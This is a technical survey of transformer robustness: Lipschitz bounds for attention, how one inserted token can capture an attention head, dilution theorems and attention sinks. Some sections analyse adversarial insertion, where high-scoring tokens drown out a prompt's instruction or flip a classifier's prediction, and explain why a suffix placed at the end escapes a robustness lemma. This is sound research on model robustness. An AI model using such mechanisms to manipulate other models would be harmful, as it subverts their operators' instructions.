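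In BERT and in GPT-2 with random weights, the Lipschitz constant grew roughly as $n^{1/4}$. Over the tested range, this is an increase of about 2.7 times, whereas $\sqrt n$ growth would give 7 times. The constant would grow at this rate if about $\sqrt n$ positions put all their attention weight on the same token, but the experiments did not test which pattern in the attention weights caused it.

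They then looked for inputs with a larger constant. Gradient ascent worked poorly, so they used the construction with one lone token, and the constant grew as $\sqrt n$. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as real ones. The random GPT-2 needed tokens of length 100, compared with 27.7 in real text, because shorter ones gave slower growth. In both cases they fed the constructed vectors directly into an attention layer and did not look for text that would produce them.

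In pretrained GPT-2, by contrast, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ on ordinary text. Castin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's learned position vectors, which make the average norm of the token vectors after normalization depend on the length of the passage. The upper bound still holds, because $R$ changes with $n$.

These results describe models from 2018 and 2019 on passages of at most 100 tokens, so they do not establish the growth rate in current models with much longer inputs. Later experiments on newer models do not measure that rate. Nair tested the softmax constant on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, but did not test the whole attention layer. Yudin, Gaponov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, measured the norm of whole attention heads, but in an image transformer with a fixed number of tokens.

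### A bound that uses the attention weights

Castin and colleagues' bound allows for the worst possible attention weights. Yudin and colleagues replace the worst case with the weights that the head actually computes. If $P$ is the matrix of attention weights, with one row per query, and $X$ is the matrix of token vectors, then the local constant at $X$ is at most

$$\|V\|\Big(\|P\|+2\|X\|^2\|A\|\max_i\|M_i\|\Big),$$

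where $M_i$ is the Jacobian of the softmax for row $i$.

The norm of $M_i$ is at most ½, the softmax's Lipschitz constant. Nair proves this by summing the absolute values in each row of the Jacobian. The row for a token with weight $p$ sums to $2p(1-p)$, which is at most ½. By symmetry, the column sums are the same. A matrix's Euclidean norm is at most the square root of the product of its largest such row and column sums, so the Jacobian's norm is also at most ½. In the Euclidean norm, the softmax attains ½ only when there are two tokens. With more, it can only approach ½, as two tokens split nearly all the weight evenly.

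Yudin and colleagues give a sharper bound for a particular row, $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)}+p_{(2)})$, where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the row's two largest weights. In the example "the red car stopped", the bound for the row of "stopped" is 0.354, and the true norm is 0.348. Inserting the meaningless token "zx", which takes 0.80 of the weight, lowers the norm to 0.23 but moves the output by 2.6.

The complete bound has to take $\|P\|$ into account as well. The table gives both quantities for 100 tokens under different patterns of attention.

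| What every position attends to | $\|P\|$ | Norm of the softmax Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 1 | 0.01 |
| Only itself | 1 | 0 |
| The same two tokens, half each | 7.1 | 0.5 |
| One shared token with half the weight, the rest equally | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| One shared token with all the weight | 10 | 0 |

Yudin and colleagues conclude that the local constant must be small when the attention weights are nearly uniform or when each query gives nearly all its weight to one token. But the second condition ensures only that the softmax term is small. If all the queries choose the same token, $\|P\|$ reaches its maximum of $\sqrt n$, the case Castin and colleagues describe. Conversely, the inequality from Nair's proof shows that $\|P\|$ is at most the square root of the largest total weight any token receives, since every row of $P$ sums to 1. So $\|P\|$ can reach 10 only if some token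 receives a total weight of at least 100.

The softmax term can still dominate. If $\|A\|R^2$ is at least 100, as the measurements on BERT suggest, and at least one token has length $R$, then $2\|X\|^2\|A\|$ is at least 200, so even the 0.01 in the first row adds at least 2 to the bound. The term becomes negligible only when each query gives almost exactly all its weight to one token.

The bound above from Yudin and colleagues can grow in proportion to $n$, because $\|X\|^2$ can be as large as $nR^2$. To compare it with the bound of Castin and colleagues, they rearrange the proof to get $\sqrt n\,(1+2\|A\|R^2)$ for a head with $\|V\|=1$. This is always below the published bound with $4n+1$. For $\|A\|R^2=100$ and long texts, the rearranged bound is about $201\sqrt n$ and the published one about $346\sqrt n$. But the version with $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$ is smaller than both, at about $173\sqrt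 n$. The newer bound's main advantage is that it adapts to the attention weights of a given input.

In a test on an image transformer, Yudin and colleagues compared several bounds with the exact norm for single heads, and theirs came closest. They had trained this model with JaSMin, their regularizer for shrinking the softmax Jacobian, so the test favoured their bound. The bound also applies to only one input. By continuity, a similar bound holds for nearby inputs, but a certificate has to cover every input in a region, and the attention weights can change within that region.

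### From one layer to a whole network

The usual bound on a deep network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' constants. Luo and colleagues show that a transformer sublayer with constant $c$ contributes a factor of at most $1+c$, because it adds its output to its input. *Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a transformer whose layers each have an attention and a feed-forward sublayer. A very large constant in one sublayer makes the bound for the whole network very large.

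The table assumes that all 24 sublayers of a 12-layer model have the same Lipschitz constant, and it ignores the input and output matrices. The certified radius is $m/(\sqrt2L)$, calculated with a margin $m$ of 10.

| Constant of each sublayer | Bound for the network | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 17 million | $4\times10^{-7}$ |
| 10 | $10^{25}$ | $7\times10^{-25}$ |

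Even when no sublayer amplifies a change, the resulting certificate can be limited to changes of a few ten-millionths of a unit. For comparison, the token vectors in the BERT and GPT-2 experiments had lengths between about 15 and 28. Castin and colleagues' bound for a single attention head is in the thousands for 1,000 tokens, and the usual bound for a layer is the sum of its heads' bounds.

Newhouse and colleagues trained transformer language models while limiting how far each weight matrix could stretch a vector. They also changed the attention formula and the residual connections, and removed layer normalization, so that every part had a finite Lipschitz constant. With a bound below 10 for the whole network, their largest model, which had 145 million parameters, predicted 21.2% of the next tokens correctly in text from the internet, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. When they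 loosened the limits until it matched the ordinary model, the bound rose to $10^{264}$. A margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of about $10^{-263}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. They used a rescaled Euclidean norm, but the rescaling makes no practical difference at this size.

The bound of $10^{264}$ does not mean that this model is fragile. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model, so it ran far from its worst case. The bound multiplies across layers, which assumes that the worst directions of all layers line up. In the 12-layer example, a change can pass through or around each of the 24 sublayers, which gives about 17 million routes through the network. Multiplying out the 24 factors of $1+c$ gives one term for each route, and the bound adds these terms as if every route pushed the output the same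 way.

Tighter methods exist, but Castin and colleagues note that estimating the Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for networks without attention, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Calculating sensitivity at a single input is much easier. Yudin and colleagues used power iteration to find the Jacobian norm of nearly all of an image transformer at each image in their test set. These norms measure how strongly the network responds to tiny changes to those images, but they don't bound its response to larger changes, which can produce inputs where the Jacobian is much larger.

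## How one inserted token can take over an attention head

We have to calculate the effect of an inserted token directly from the softmax formula, because insertion adds a full-length vector, while a Jacobian describes small changes to tokens already in the text.

### The score that captures a head

Take a single query and let $z_j$ be its scaled scores, after the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, with the tokens already present. The softmax divides by their total, $Z=\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Now insert $k$ tokens that all have the scaled score $s$. They add $ke^s$ to the total, so their combined share of the attention weight is

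$$p=\frac{ke^s}{ke^s+Z}.$$

The ratio of inserted weight to remaining weight, $p/(1-p)$, is then $ke^s/Z$. Taking logarithms gives the score that the inserted tokens need for any chosen share:

$$s=\ln Z-\ln k+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This follows from the softmax formula and holds for any attention head and query. The last term is 0 when the inserted token gets half the attention weight and 4.6 when it gets 99%.

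Suppose the text has 1,000 tokens that all score zero, so $Z=1{,}000$ and $\ln Z\approx 6.9$. One inserted token needs a score of 6.9 to get half the attention weight and 11.5 to get 99%. Twenty inserted tokens with equal scores need only 3.9 each to get half the weight in total, which is $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ less than a single token needs.

| Scaled score of each inserted token | Share of one token | Combined share of twenty |
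|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 13% |
| 4 | 5% | 52% |
| 6 | 29% | 89% |
| 8 | 75% | 98% |
| 10 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 99.4% | 99.97% |

Lengthening the text is a weak defence because the score an inserted token needs grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. To take half the attention weight, the token needs a score of 6.9 against 1,000 tokens at score zero and 13.8 against 1,000,000. Repeating the inserted token is also a weak attack, because doubling the number of copies lowers the score each one needs by only 0.7.

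Real tokens do not all score zero, and the score an inserted token needs to get half the weight, $\ln Z$, depends on the existing scores. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, and $\ln Z$ always lies between the highest existing score and that score plus $\ln n$. If one of the 1,000 tokens scores 10 and the rest score zero, the inserted token needs 10.04. If the scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 2, $Z$ averages about 7,400 and the inserted token needs about 8.9. For an inserted token of a given score, a head that focuses strongly on one token is harder to capture than a head that spreads its weight.

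This can also happen without an attacker. *SSA* (2025) describes the same effect in models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. When the gap between scores passes a threshold, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the largest one, and the head's output depends almost entirely on a single token. Inputs unlike the training data could trigger this and make the model fail at tasks that need information from many tokens. The threshold is fairly wide, though, because a token's score must rise by 9.2 units to take its softmax weight from 1% to 99%.

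### What happens to the existing text

The weights for one query always sum to 1, so whatever the inserted tokens gain, the others lose. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, call this simplex competition, after the geometric name for the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1. They prove that appending tokens multiplies the weight on any group of existing tokens by

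$$\frac{Z}{Z+Z_{\text{added}}},$$

where $Z_{\text{added}}$ is the sum of the new tokens' exponentiated scores. The proof takes one line, because the numerator of each old weight stays the same and only the denominator grows. For $k$ tokens of equal score, the factor is $1-p$.

If an instruction at the start of a prompt holds 30% of a head's weight and an inserted token takes 90%, the instruction's share drops to 3%. The instruction is still in the prompt and nothing contradicts it, but this head now passes on a tenth as much information from it.

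An inserted token scales down the weight of every existing token by the same factor. When "zx" enters "the red car stopped", "car" and "red" both drop to about a fifth of their old weight, and "car" still has 2.7 times the weight of "red". So within one head and for one query, an insertion cannot suppress one passage and spare another. Its effect can differ across heads, since the same token may score highly in a head that attends to the instruction and poorly in a head that attends to the question.

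The lemma assumes that the existing scores stay the same. This holds exactly in the first layer if the other tokens keep their positions. In later layers it depends on the mask. With a causal mask, tokens before the inserted one have the same keys and values in every layer, but the inserted token may already have changed the query at a later position through earlier layers. The existing scores then change, and weight can also shift among the existing tokens.

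### What the head writes

The attention weight determines how much of the inserted token enters the output, and its value vector determines what enters. Let $o$ be the head's output before the insertion and $v$ the value of the inserted token (or the average value, if there are several with equal scores). The old values still average to $o$, since their relative weights have not changed, so the new output is

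$$o'=(1-p)\,o+p\,v,$$

and the output moves by $p\,\|v-o\|$. For "zx", this gives the same move of 2.6 as the direct calculation.

As $p$ increases, the output moves in a straight line from $o$ towards $v$ and never goes past $v$. An inserted token whose value is close to $o$ could hold 99% of the weight and change the output very little. If its value is close to zero, the output shrinks to about $(1-p)o$, so the head contributes almost nothing when $p$ is close to 1. To make the head produce a particular output, the token needs both a high score and a value that points in the right direction, and these depend on different matrices. Attention weights alone are therefore not enough to determine whether a capture is harmful.

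Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, used the same distinction to model whole classifiers. They started by proving that transformers cannot represent additive functions, which add up a fixed contribution from each token. If a text consists of one token repeated, every copy has the same value, so the average is the same for two copies as for fifty, but an additive function would keep growing. The proof leaves out position vectors, but the researchers ran their experiments on ordinary models that have them. They trained BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller version of BERT on artificial texts labeled by an additive rule, then repeated the word "perfect" more and more times. The models' outputs stayed almost constant, whereas simple networks without attention learned the rule with some error.

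Their replacement, called SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, an importance $s$ and a value $v$. The predicted log odds of the two classes (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are the average of the values, weighted by a softmax over the importances. Inserting a token into a SLALOM's input changes the log odds by exactly the amount the formula above gives.

Suppose a film review has log odds of 3 in favour of "positive" and $Z=100$, and someone inserts a word with value −2. The prediction flips when $3(1-p)-2p$ falls below zero, which happens when the word's attention weight $p$ exceeds 60%. One copy is enough if the word's importance is just over 5, but at importance 0, flipping the prediction takes more than 150 copies. In an additive model, two copies of a word with weight −2 would flip the prediction, whatever the word's importance.

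Leemann and colleagues tested how well SLALOM predicts a trained classifier's output after they removed up to ten random words from a text. Its error was up to 70% lower than that of the closest competing method. This supports the idea that competition for attention weight shapes whole networks as well as single heads, though the test used sentiment classifiers and random deletions, not adversarially chosen words. In one review, "the" had a positive value but very little importance, so other words easily outweighed it, as is probably true of most words in most texts.

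### Whether real scores get that high

Castin and colleagues give $R^2\gamma$ values of 100 to 1,000 for BERT and GPT-2, which seem more than large enough for one token to take over a head. The lone token in their construction scores $2R^2\gamma$ higher than its competitors, an advantage of at least 200, while 11.5 would be enough to take 99% of the attention weight when competing with 1,000 tokens. The supporting data they plot cover only BERT, using three heads in each layer and five passages of 50 tokens.

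$R^2\gamma$ describes what a head's matrices would do if every token lay along one ideal direction. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.036$. If the query points in a random direction and everything else is ideal, an advantage of 200 shrinks to about 7. If all the vectors are random, this direction contributes a difference of about 0.2. Trained queries and keys are not random, so the actual advantage is somewhere in between. This rough calculation shows that it depends almost entirely on how well the vectors align with the ideal direction.

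An attacker who types text has limited control over alignment. In the first layer, an inserted token's key depends only on its embedding and perhaps its position, so the attacker must choose from a finite set of keys. In later layers the key also depends on the surrounding tokens, so inserting several tokens gives the attacker more options than inserting one, but the attacker can influence those keys only indirectly.

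The token also has to work in many heads at once. All 12 heads in a layer of BERT or GPT-2 compute their keys from the same vector. Suppose the heads respond to 12 perpendicular directions and the token divides its length equally among them. Its component along each direction is then $1/\sqrt{12}$ of its length, so a token that could score 100 in one head scores about 29 in each. That would still be plenty with ideal queries. Poorly aligned queries might reduce the 100 to 7, which would leave about 2 per head, and in the table a single token with a score of 2 gets less than 1% of the weight. Heads with similar matrices would make this easier, and an attacker may need only a few of the heads.

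Scores on ordinary text are much lower than the theoretical maximum. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma language models and recorded the gap between the highest and lowest scaled scores in each head.

| Model | Average spread | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
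| Gemma 2B | 5.69 | 2.28 | 14.78 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.82 | 0.09 | 32.74 |

They also prove that with $n$ tokens and a spread of $\delta$, no token can receive more than $e^\delta/n$ of the weight. That limit is about 7% for a head with the average spread in Gemma 2B. For one token to receive half the weight in a text of 4,000 tokens, the spread has to be at least 8.3, and for 99% it has to be at least 12.9. The average head was far below both figures on this file, but the largest spreads in both models exceeded them. So at least some heads in trained models can produce scores high enough for capture, even when nobody is trying to cause it.

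This was one file, and the spread on ordinary text does not limit the spread that a carefully chosen token could produce. Veličković and colleagues suggest that training keeps spreads small, partly because the gradient that would push the scores further apart fades once the softmax is already sharp. That effect does not train the model to limit the score of a token it rarely or never saw in training.

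### The distance between a text and the same text with one more token

A Lipschitz bound can cover an insertion only if it uses a distance defined between texts of different lengths. Castin and colleagues' length-independent bound does so by using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures root-mean-square movement between two distributions of token vectors that can have different numbers of points.

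Before the insertion each token carries a share of $1/n$, and afterwards each carries $1/(n+1)$. To turn the first distribution into the second, take the excess from every old token and move it to the new one. The excess adds up to $1/(n+1)$, and it travels at most $2R$, because all the vectors have length at most $R$. The mean squared movement is therefore at most $4R^2/(n+1)$, so the distance is at most

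$$\frac{2R}{\sqrt{n+1}}.$$

For 1,000 tokens of norm 20, a typical norm in BERT, this is about 1.3. The same argument gives $2R\sqrt{k/(n+k)}$ for $k$ inserted tokens, which is about 5.6 for twenty.

In this distance, an insertion is a small change, and inserting a comma may be as small a change as inserting a token that captures the head. Whether the output changes little depends on the Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues' bound on this constant grows exponentially with $\|A\|R^2$. But the output distribution can never move further than $2R\|V\|$, so for 1,000 tokens the bound adds information only if $\|A\|R^2$ is below about 1. In BERT and GPT-2, $\|A\|R^2$ is at least 100, since $\gamma$ cannot exceed $\|A\|$.

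Even a small Lipschitz constant would not rule out a large change at one position, because the distance between the outputs is an average over all positions. If a layer's constant in this distance is $\|V\|$, an insertion that moves the input distribution by $2R/\sqrt{n+1}$ moves the output distribution by at most $2R\|V\|/\sqrt{n+1}$. This bound still allows a complete reversal at one position. If one of the $n+1$ outputs moves by $2R\|V\|$, the furthest any output can go, and the others stay fixed, the root-mean-square change is exactly $2R\|V\|/\sqrt{n+1}$.

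A language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last position, so a change at that one position may be all that matters. An average over positions can hide this change, and the causal mask makes the problem worse. A token inserted just before the end cannot affect earlier positions, so nearly all positions in a long prompt stay unchanged and keep the average change small, while the last position may change completely.

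For masked attention, Castin and colleagues use a different distance that accounts for each token's position. It is infinite between two texts whose tokens occupy different shares of the positions, as is always true of texts with $n$ and $n+1$ tokens. Their length-independent theorem for masked attention therefore does not bound the effect of an insertion.

It is more useful to fix one query, such as the one at the last position, and limit the inserted token's weight directly. With vectors of length at most $R$, every scaled score lies between $-\|A\|R^2$ and $\|A\|R^2$. The best case for the inserted token is that it has the highest possible score and all $n$ others have the lowest, so

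$$p\le\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-2\|A\|R^2}}.$$

The output at that position moves by at most $2R\|V\|$ times the inserted token's attention weight. Among 1,000 other tokens, that weight is at most 0.7% if $\|A\|R^2$ is 1 and 75% if it is 4. At 100, the cap is effectively 100% for any realistic text length. To guarantee that one inserted token never gets more than 10% of the weight among 1,000 others, $\|A\|R^2$ would have to be at most 2.4, about one fortieth of the low end of the measurements. The same cap would apply to every ordinary token, so the head could no longer focus on a single relevant word in a long text.

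Vuckovic and colleagues proved a bound of the same kind for a fixed query and two texts of different lengths. For dot-product attention, its constant also contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|R^2}$. They use the bound to suggest why some language models ignore negation. Kassner and Schütze had found that a model completes both "A beagle is a type of" and "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". Vuckovic and colleagues hypothesize that attention is too smooth, so inserting "not" barely changes the representation and the final layer cannot distinguish the two sentences.

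With the constants measured in trained models, however, the bound allows any change, so it cannot explain why "not" has so little effect. According to the formula $p\,\|v-o\|$, "not" could have little effect on a head either because it receives little weight or because its value is close to the head's output before the insertion. The attention weights and value vectors would show which is true, but Vuckovic and colleagues left testing their hypothesis to future work.

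## How sequence length, depth and training change one token's influence

Vuckovic and colleagues suspected that a word like "not" can get lost because attention is too smooth. Several theorems support this idea by showing that, under certain conditions, one token has less influence as the text gets longer. The conditions cap the size of the attention scores, so how much the theorems limit a token's influence in a real model depends on its scores after training.

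Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) made an early argument for robustness in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*. They attacked self-attention models and older recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a running summary forward. The self-attention models were harder to fool on sentiment analysis, machine translation and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Hsieh and colleagues also gave a theoretical explanation. According to Hahn's (2019) summary in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, a single layer with one head is robust to perturbations if the embeddings are spread uniformly over the unit sphere, meaning that they all have length 1 and point in random directions.

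A short calculation suggests that assuming token vectors have length 1 strongly limits one token's influence. If the query and key matrices leave these vectors unchanged, every score is a cosine between −1 and 1, so no token among 100 can receive more than 7% of the weight. In 768 dimensions most of these cosines are close to zero, so each token gets about 1%, and replacing one token changes about 1% of the weighted average. But if the vectors have length 20, which is typical of BERT, the same cosines are multiplied by 400, and one token can receive nearly all the weight.

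### Exchanging one symbol in a long input

Hahn dropped the assumption about embeddings and allowed any number of heads and layers. He proved in Lemma 5 that, for a transformer with softmax attention and fixed parameters, replacing any one symbol except the last in an input of $n$ symbols changes the vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by $n$. The model computes its answer from this vector.

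The proof starts from the fact that fixed parameters keep all scaled scores between some $-A$ and $A$. The same worst-case argument as for an inserted token shows that no token's weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^A}{e^A+(n-1)e^{-A}}\le\frac{e^{2A}}{n-1}.$$

The proof then follows the change through the layers. Before the first layer, only the exchanged position differs, by the distance $D$ between the two embeddings. Every other position gives it a weight of order $1/n$, so the first layer moves every other position by order $1/n$. In the second layer, a position can receive the change directly from the exchanged symbol, again with a small weight, or through the other positions, which have themselves moved very little. Both contributions are of order $1/n$. After $k$ layers with $H$ heads each, the bound for every position except the exchanged one is

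$$\frac{H^kC^{2k}D}{n},\qquad C=2\,(1+e^{2A}+L),$$

where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the feed-forward part.

The published proof compares the two weighted averages as if the attention weights stayed the same, but exchanging a symbol also changes the weights. At the other positions, this change adds another term of order $1/n$, because the exchanged symbol never has much weight and the other scores barely change. The $1/n$ rate is therefore correct, but the constant needs to change.

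The lemma covers models without a causal mask. With a mask, positions near the start have few tokens to attend to, so exchanging an early token can change them a lot. Repeating the argument for $k$ masked layers gives a bound that falls more slowly, like $(\ln n)^{k-1}/n$, but still tends to zero.

An attacker who replaces twenty symbols can change the output by at most twenty times the bound, because the bound applies to each replacement in turn. The lemma excludes the last symbol because its vector feeds directly into the answer. So if an attacker's suffix ends the input and the model predicts the next token from the suffix's last token, the lemma does not limit that token's influence.

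### How long the input has to be

The cap on one token's weight starts to matter when the sequence length $n$ exceeds about $e^{2A}$, where $2A$ is the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. The table lists this length for several gaps.

| Gap between scores | Where it occurs | Cap falls to 50% at | Cap falls to 1% at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Scores between −1 and 1 | 8 tokens | 730 tokens |
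| 5.69 | Average head of Gemma 2B on a code file | 300 | 29,000 |
| 14.78 | Widest gap in Gemma 2B on that file | 2.6 million | 260 million |
| 200 | Lowest advantage in Castin and colleagues' construction for BERT and GPT-2 | $7\times10^{86}$ | $7\times10^{88}$ |

On ordinary text, the average head therefore dilutes any one token's influence in sequences of a few thousand tokens, but for the sharpest heads the cap has no effect even at a million tokens.

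The bound for the whole network takes effect only for much longer texts, because its constant multiplies from layer to layer. With scores between −1 and 1 and $L=1$, $C$ is about 19. For 12 layers of 12 heads, the factor in front of $D/n$ is then about $3\times10^{43}$, so the lemma guarantees that the output moves less than the input only when the text has more tokens than that. As with the product of layer constants, the real change could be far smaller than the bound.

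Hahn notes that for any given length, one can build a transformer that handles all shorter inputs perfectly, as long as the number of heads, layers or parameters can grow with that length. He does not consider his results conclusive evidence about practical systems.

### When each head selects a single token

Hahn's Theorem 1 covers hard attention, in which a head gives all its weight to the token with the highest score, and it holds for parameters of any size. For any fraction $F$ below 1, one can fix some of the symbols in a long binary input of length $n$, leaving at least $Fn$ free, so that the output depends on at most $c$ of the free symbols, where $c$ does not grow with $n$. With $F=0.99$, for example, fixing 1% of the symbols can make the model ignore all but a constant number of the rest.

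The fixed symbols capture attention, and the proof removes the transformer's layers one at a time. In the first layer, each head has only two possible queries at each position, because the symbol there is either 0 or 1. For each query, the proof ranks all positions by the highest score each could reach with either symbol.

1. Some positions may rank among the top $k$ for many heads at once. Fix such a position to the symbol that gives a large group of those heads their highest possible score. These heads will then ignore every position ranked lower. Since each choice settles many heads, this step uses up few symbols.
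2. Fix a small random share of the remaining symbols. A head remains unsettled only if none of its top $k$ positions happens to receive the symbol with the highest score, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows.
3. Apply the Lovász local lemma, a result in probability that guarantees a way to avoid many unlikely events at once if each depends on only a few others. It shows that at least one choice of symbols settles every head.

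Each output of the first layer now depends on a limited number of free symbols, namely its own and those its heads can still select. One can treat these outputs as the inputs of a network with one layer fewer and repeat the procedure. Every round after the first begins by fixing any symbols that feed into too many of the new inputs.

If each input to a layer depends on at most $c$ symbols, each output depends on at most $c\,(2^ckH+1)$. With one head and $k=10$, this bound grows from 1 to 21 after the first layer and to about 440 million after the second. The proof needs a larger $k$, which makes the bound larger still. The bound does not depend on the length of the text, but the theorem matters in practice only for enormous inputs or very shallow networks.

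The theorem and Lemma 5 are consistent because they cover different cases, although the theorem seems to give a few tokens great influence and the lemma makes each token's influence negligible. The theorem concerns hard attention, the limit of softmax as the scores grow without bound, where the cap $e^{2A}/(n-1)$ never falls below 1. It also fixes a constant share of the symbols rather than a constant number. Even under softmax, $n/100$ exchanges that each change the output by order $1/n$ can add up to a change that does not shrink with length.

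One of Hahn's examples, checking that a string contains only 1s, shows the difference. A hard-attention head can do this by selecting a 0 whenever there is one, so a single 0 among a million 1s reverses the answer. A softmax head that scores each 0 at 10 and each 1 at zero gives a lone 0 about 96% of the weight in a string of 1,000 symbols, but only about 2% in a string of a million.

### Dilution can shrink the margin too

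Even a small change in the output can change the answer. A classifier's certified radius is proportional to its margin, and attention dilution, the fall in each token's weight as the text grows, can reduce the margin as fast as it reduces a token's effect.

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built transformers in which exactly this happens. One of them decides whether a string starts with a 1. An extra token at the front collects the answer, with a score of $c$ for the first symbol and 0 for everything else, and only the first symbol has a nonzero value. For $n$ tokens in total, the final logit is

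$$s=\pm\frac12\cdot\frac{e^c}{e^c+n-1}.$$

With $c=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the logit is ±0.0014, so the model gives "yes" a probability of 50.03% or 49.97%. It is always right, and changing the first symbol always reverses its answer, although the logit moves by only 0.0027. The second construction checks whether the number of 1s is odd, so changing any symbol reverses the answer. Its logit at the same length is about 1.5 millionths. Both constructions classified random strings of up to 1,000 symbols perfectly. However, when Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to tell odd from even, none learned to do it under any of the many settings they tried.

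Later parts of the network can also undo the dilution. Chiang and Cholak added a layer that reduces the vector to $s$, $-s$ and zeros, then applied layer normalization without the small constant $\epsilon$. Dividing by the standard deviation turns $\pm s$ into $\pm\sqrt{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of entries, however small $s$ was. Lemma 5 doesn't apply here because it requires the layers between attention steps to be Lipschitz, and normalization is not Lipschitz without $\epsilon$. With the usual $\epsilon$, it is Lipschitz and the lemma applies. In their tests, normalization with a nonzero $\epsilon$ made the models more confident than no normalization did, but confidence still fell as the strings got longer.

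Dilution also makes it harder for a model to find an important token. In a more realistic version of the first construction, where the other symbols also have nonzero values, the first symbol is guaranteed to decide the answer only if $c>\ln(n-1)$. This threshold is the score at which the capture formula gives a token half the weight, and it is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens. A model that has learned a high enough score for short strings may therefore fail on longer ones. When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers on strings of length 10 and tested them on length 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing.

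To fix this, they multiply every score by $\ln n$. With $c=1$, the first symbol then receives $n/(2n-1)$ of the weight, which is more than half at any length, and the models learned the task perfectly from every training length. The change also improved English-to-Vietnamese translation when training used sentences of up to 20 tokens and testing used longer ones, raising BLEU, a score of overlap with human translations, from 11.4 to 12.4. It made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths.

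Multiplying the attention scores by $\ln n$ removes the protection that Lemma 5 describes. The cap on a token's weight becomes $n^{2A}/(n-1)$, which no longer falls with length once $A$ reaches ½. A token that scores 1 higher than the rest before the multiplication gets about half the weight in a text of any length, whether it is useful or inserted.

### How training concentrates the weights

Lemma 5 holds the parameters fixed, but training changes them, and so changes the largest possible score. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, studied a simplified attention head with a trainable score and a trainable value vector for each token. Its output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the softmax of the scores. The loss favors outputs that point in a fixed direction, and training follows gradient flow, which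 is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

During training, the weights concentrate on one token, although equal weights would also solve the task because all the values could learn the right direction equally well. The concentration happens because scores and values reinforce each other. A token's score rises if its value points further in the right direction than the weighted average does, and a token with more weight receives larger updates to its value, which raises its score again. Varre and colleagues prove that if all scores start equal, the order of the tokens never changes and the gaps between their values, measured along the target direction, keep growing. In the limit, the token whose value started furthest along that direction holds all the weight.

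The attention weights concentrate slowly, because the measure of accumulated training that drives the concentration grows only with the logarithm of time. This fits the suggestion by Veličković and colleagues that the gradient fades once the softmax is sharp, although in this simple model with a classification loss it never fades fast enough to stop the concentration. With squared error, it does fade fast enough, and the weights concentrate only partly. The same concentration did not appear in experiments with a sigmoid, which converts each score to a weight separately, so that tokens do not share a fixed total.

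The proof treats the scores as free parameters, whereas a real head computes them from the tokens, and it assumes that the gradient always points along the target direction. The effect still appeared in experiments where the gradient did not stay aligned. Varre and colleagues also compared two seven-billion-parameter language models with matched training, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention. The softmax model's heads put a much larger share of their weight on the highest-scoring token.

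To test whether this makes a model fragile, they divided a vocabulary into equal sets and built each text from the words of one set. The classifier had to name the set. Any single word revealed the answer, so a model that used all the words would hardly react to one wrong word. An attacker who could change one word easily reversed the predictions of a softmax transformer with one layer and one head. A simple calculation shows why. With 50 words of equal weight, one replacement affects 2% of the average, but if one word holds 99% of the weight, replacing it with a high-scoring word from another set changes almost all of the average.

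The effect gradually disappeared as Varre and colleagues added heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different words. If four heads each rely on a different word, replacing one of those words corrupts a quarter of the evidence, provided the new word does not also attract the other heads. The constant in Lemma 5 instead grows with both heads and layers, because the lemma allows for the worst case, in which all heads respond to the same token and their errors add up. The experiment shows that training can lead heads to rely on different words, but in this task every word carried the whole answer. In ordinary text, an instruction may appear only once, so the other heads may have no other words to rely on.

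### Attention sinks

Many attention heads in language models put most of their weight on one token, often the first, regardless of the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Attention sinks are a case of attention capture that occurs without an attacker.

The causal mask prevents the first token from receiving information from other tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that this token's vector is long, but its keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. Because its value is short, the head's output shrinks as more attention weight goes to this token.

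This also dampens the effect of the remaining tokens. If the sink holds a share $p$ of the weight, a small change in another token's value is multiplied by $1-p$ in the output. A change that must pass through two successive heads, each with a 90% sink, shrinks a hundredfold. Some researchers argue that this is why sinks exist, since without them a deep transformer would mix its tokens until their vectors became too similar. In Gemma 7B, a change to the second token's vector spreads less to other tokens when the text begins with the usual start marker, which serves as the sink. This comparison shows that the marker affects robustness, but it doesn't establish why sinks form, and a model trained with the marker may also behave unusually without it.

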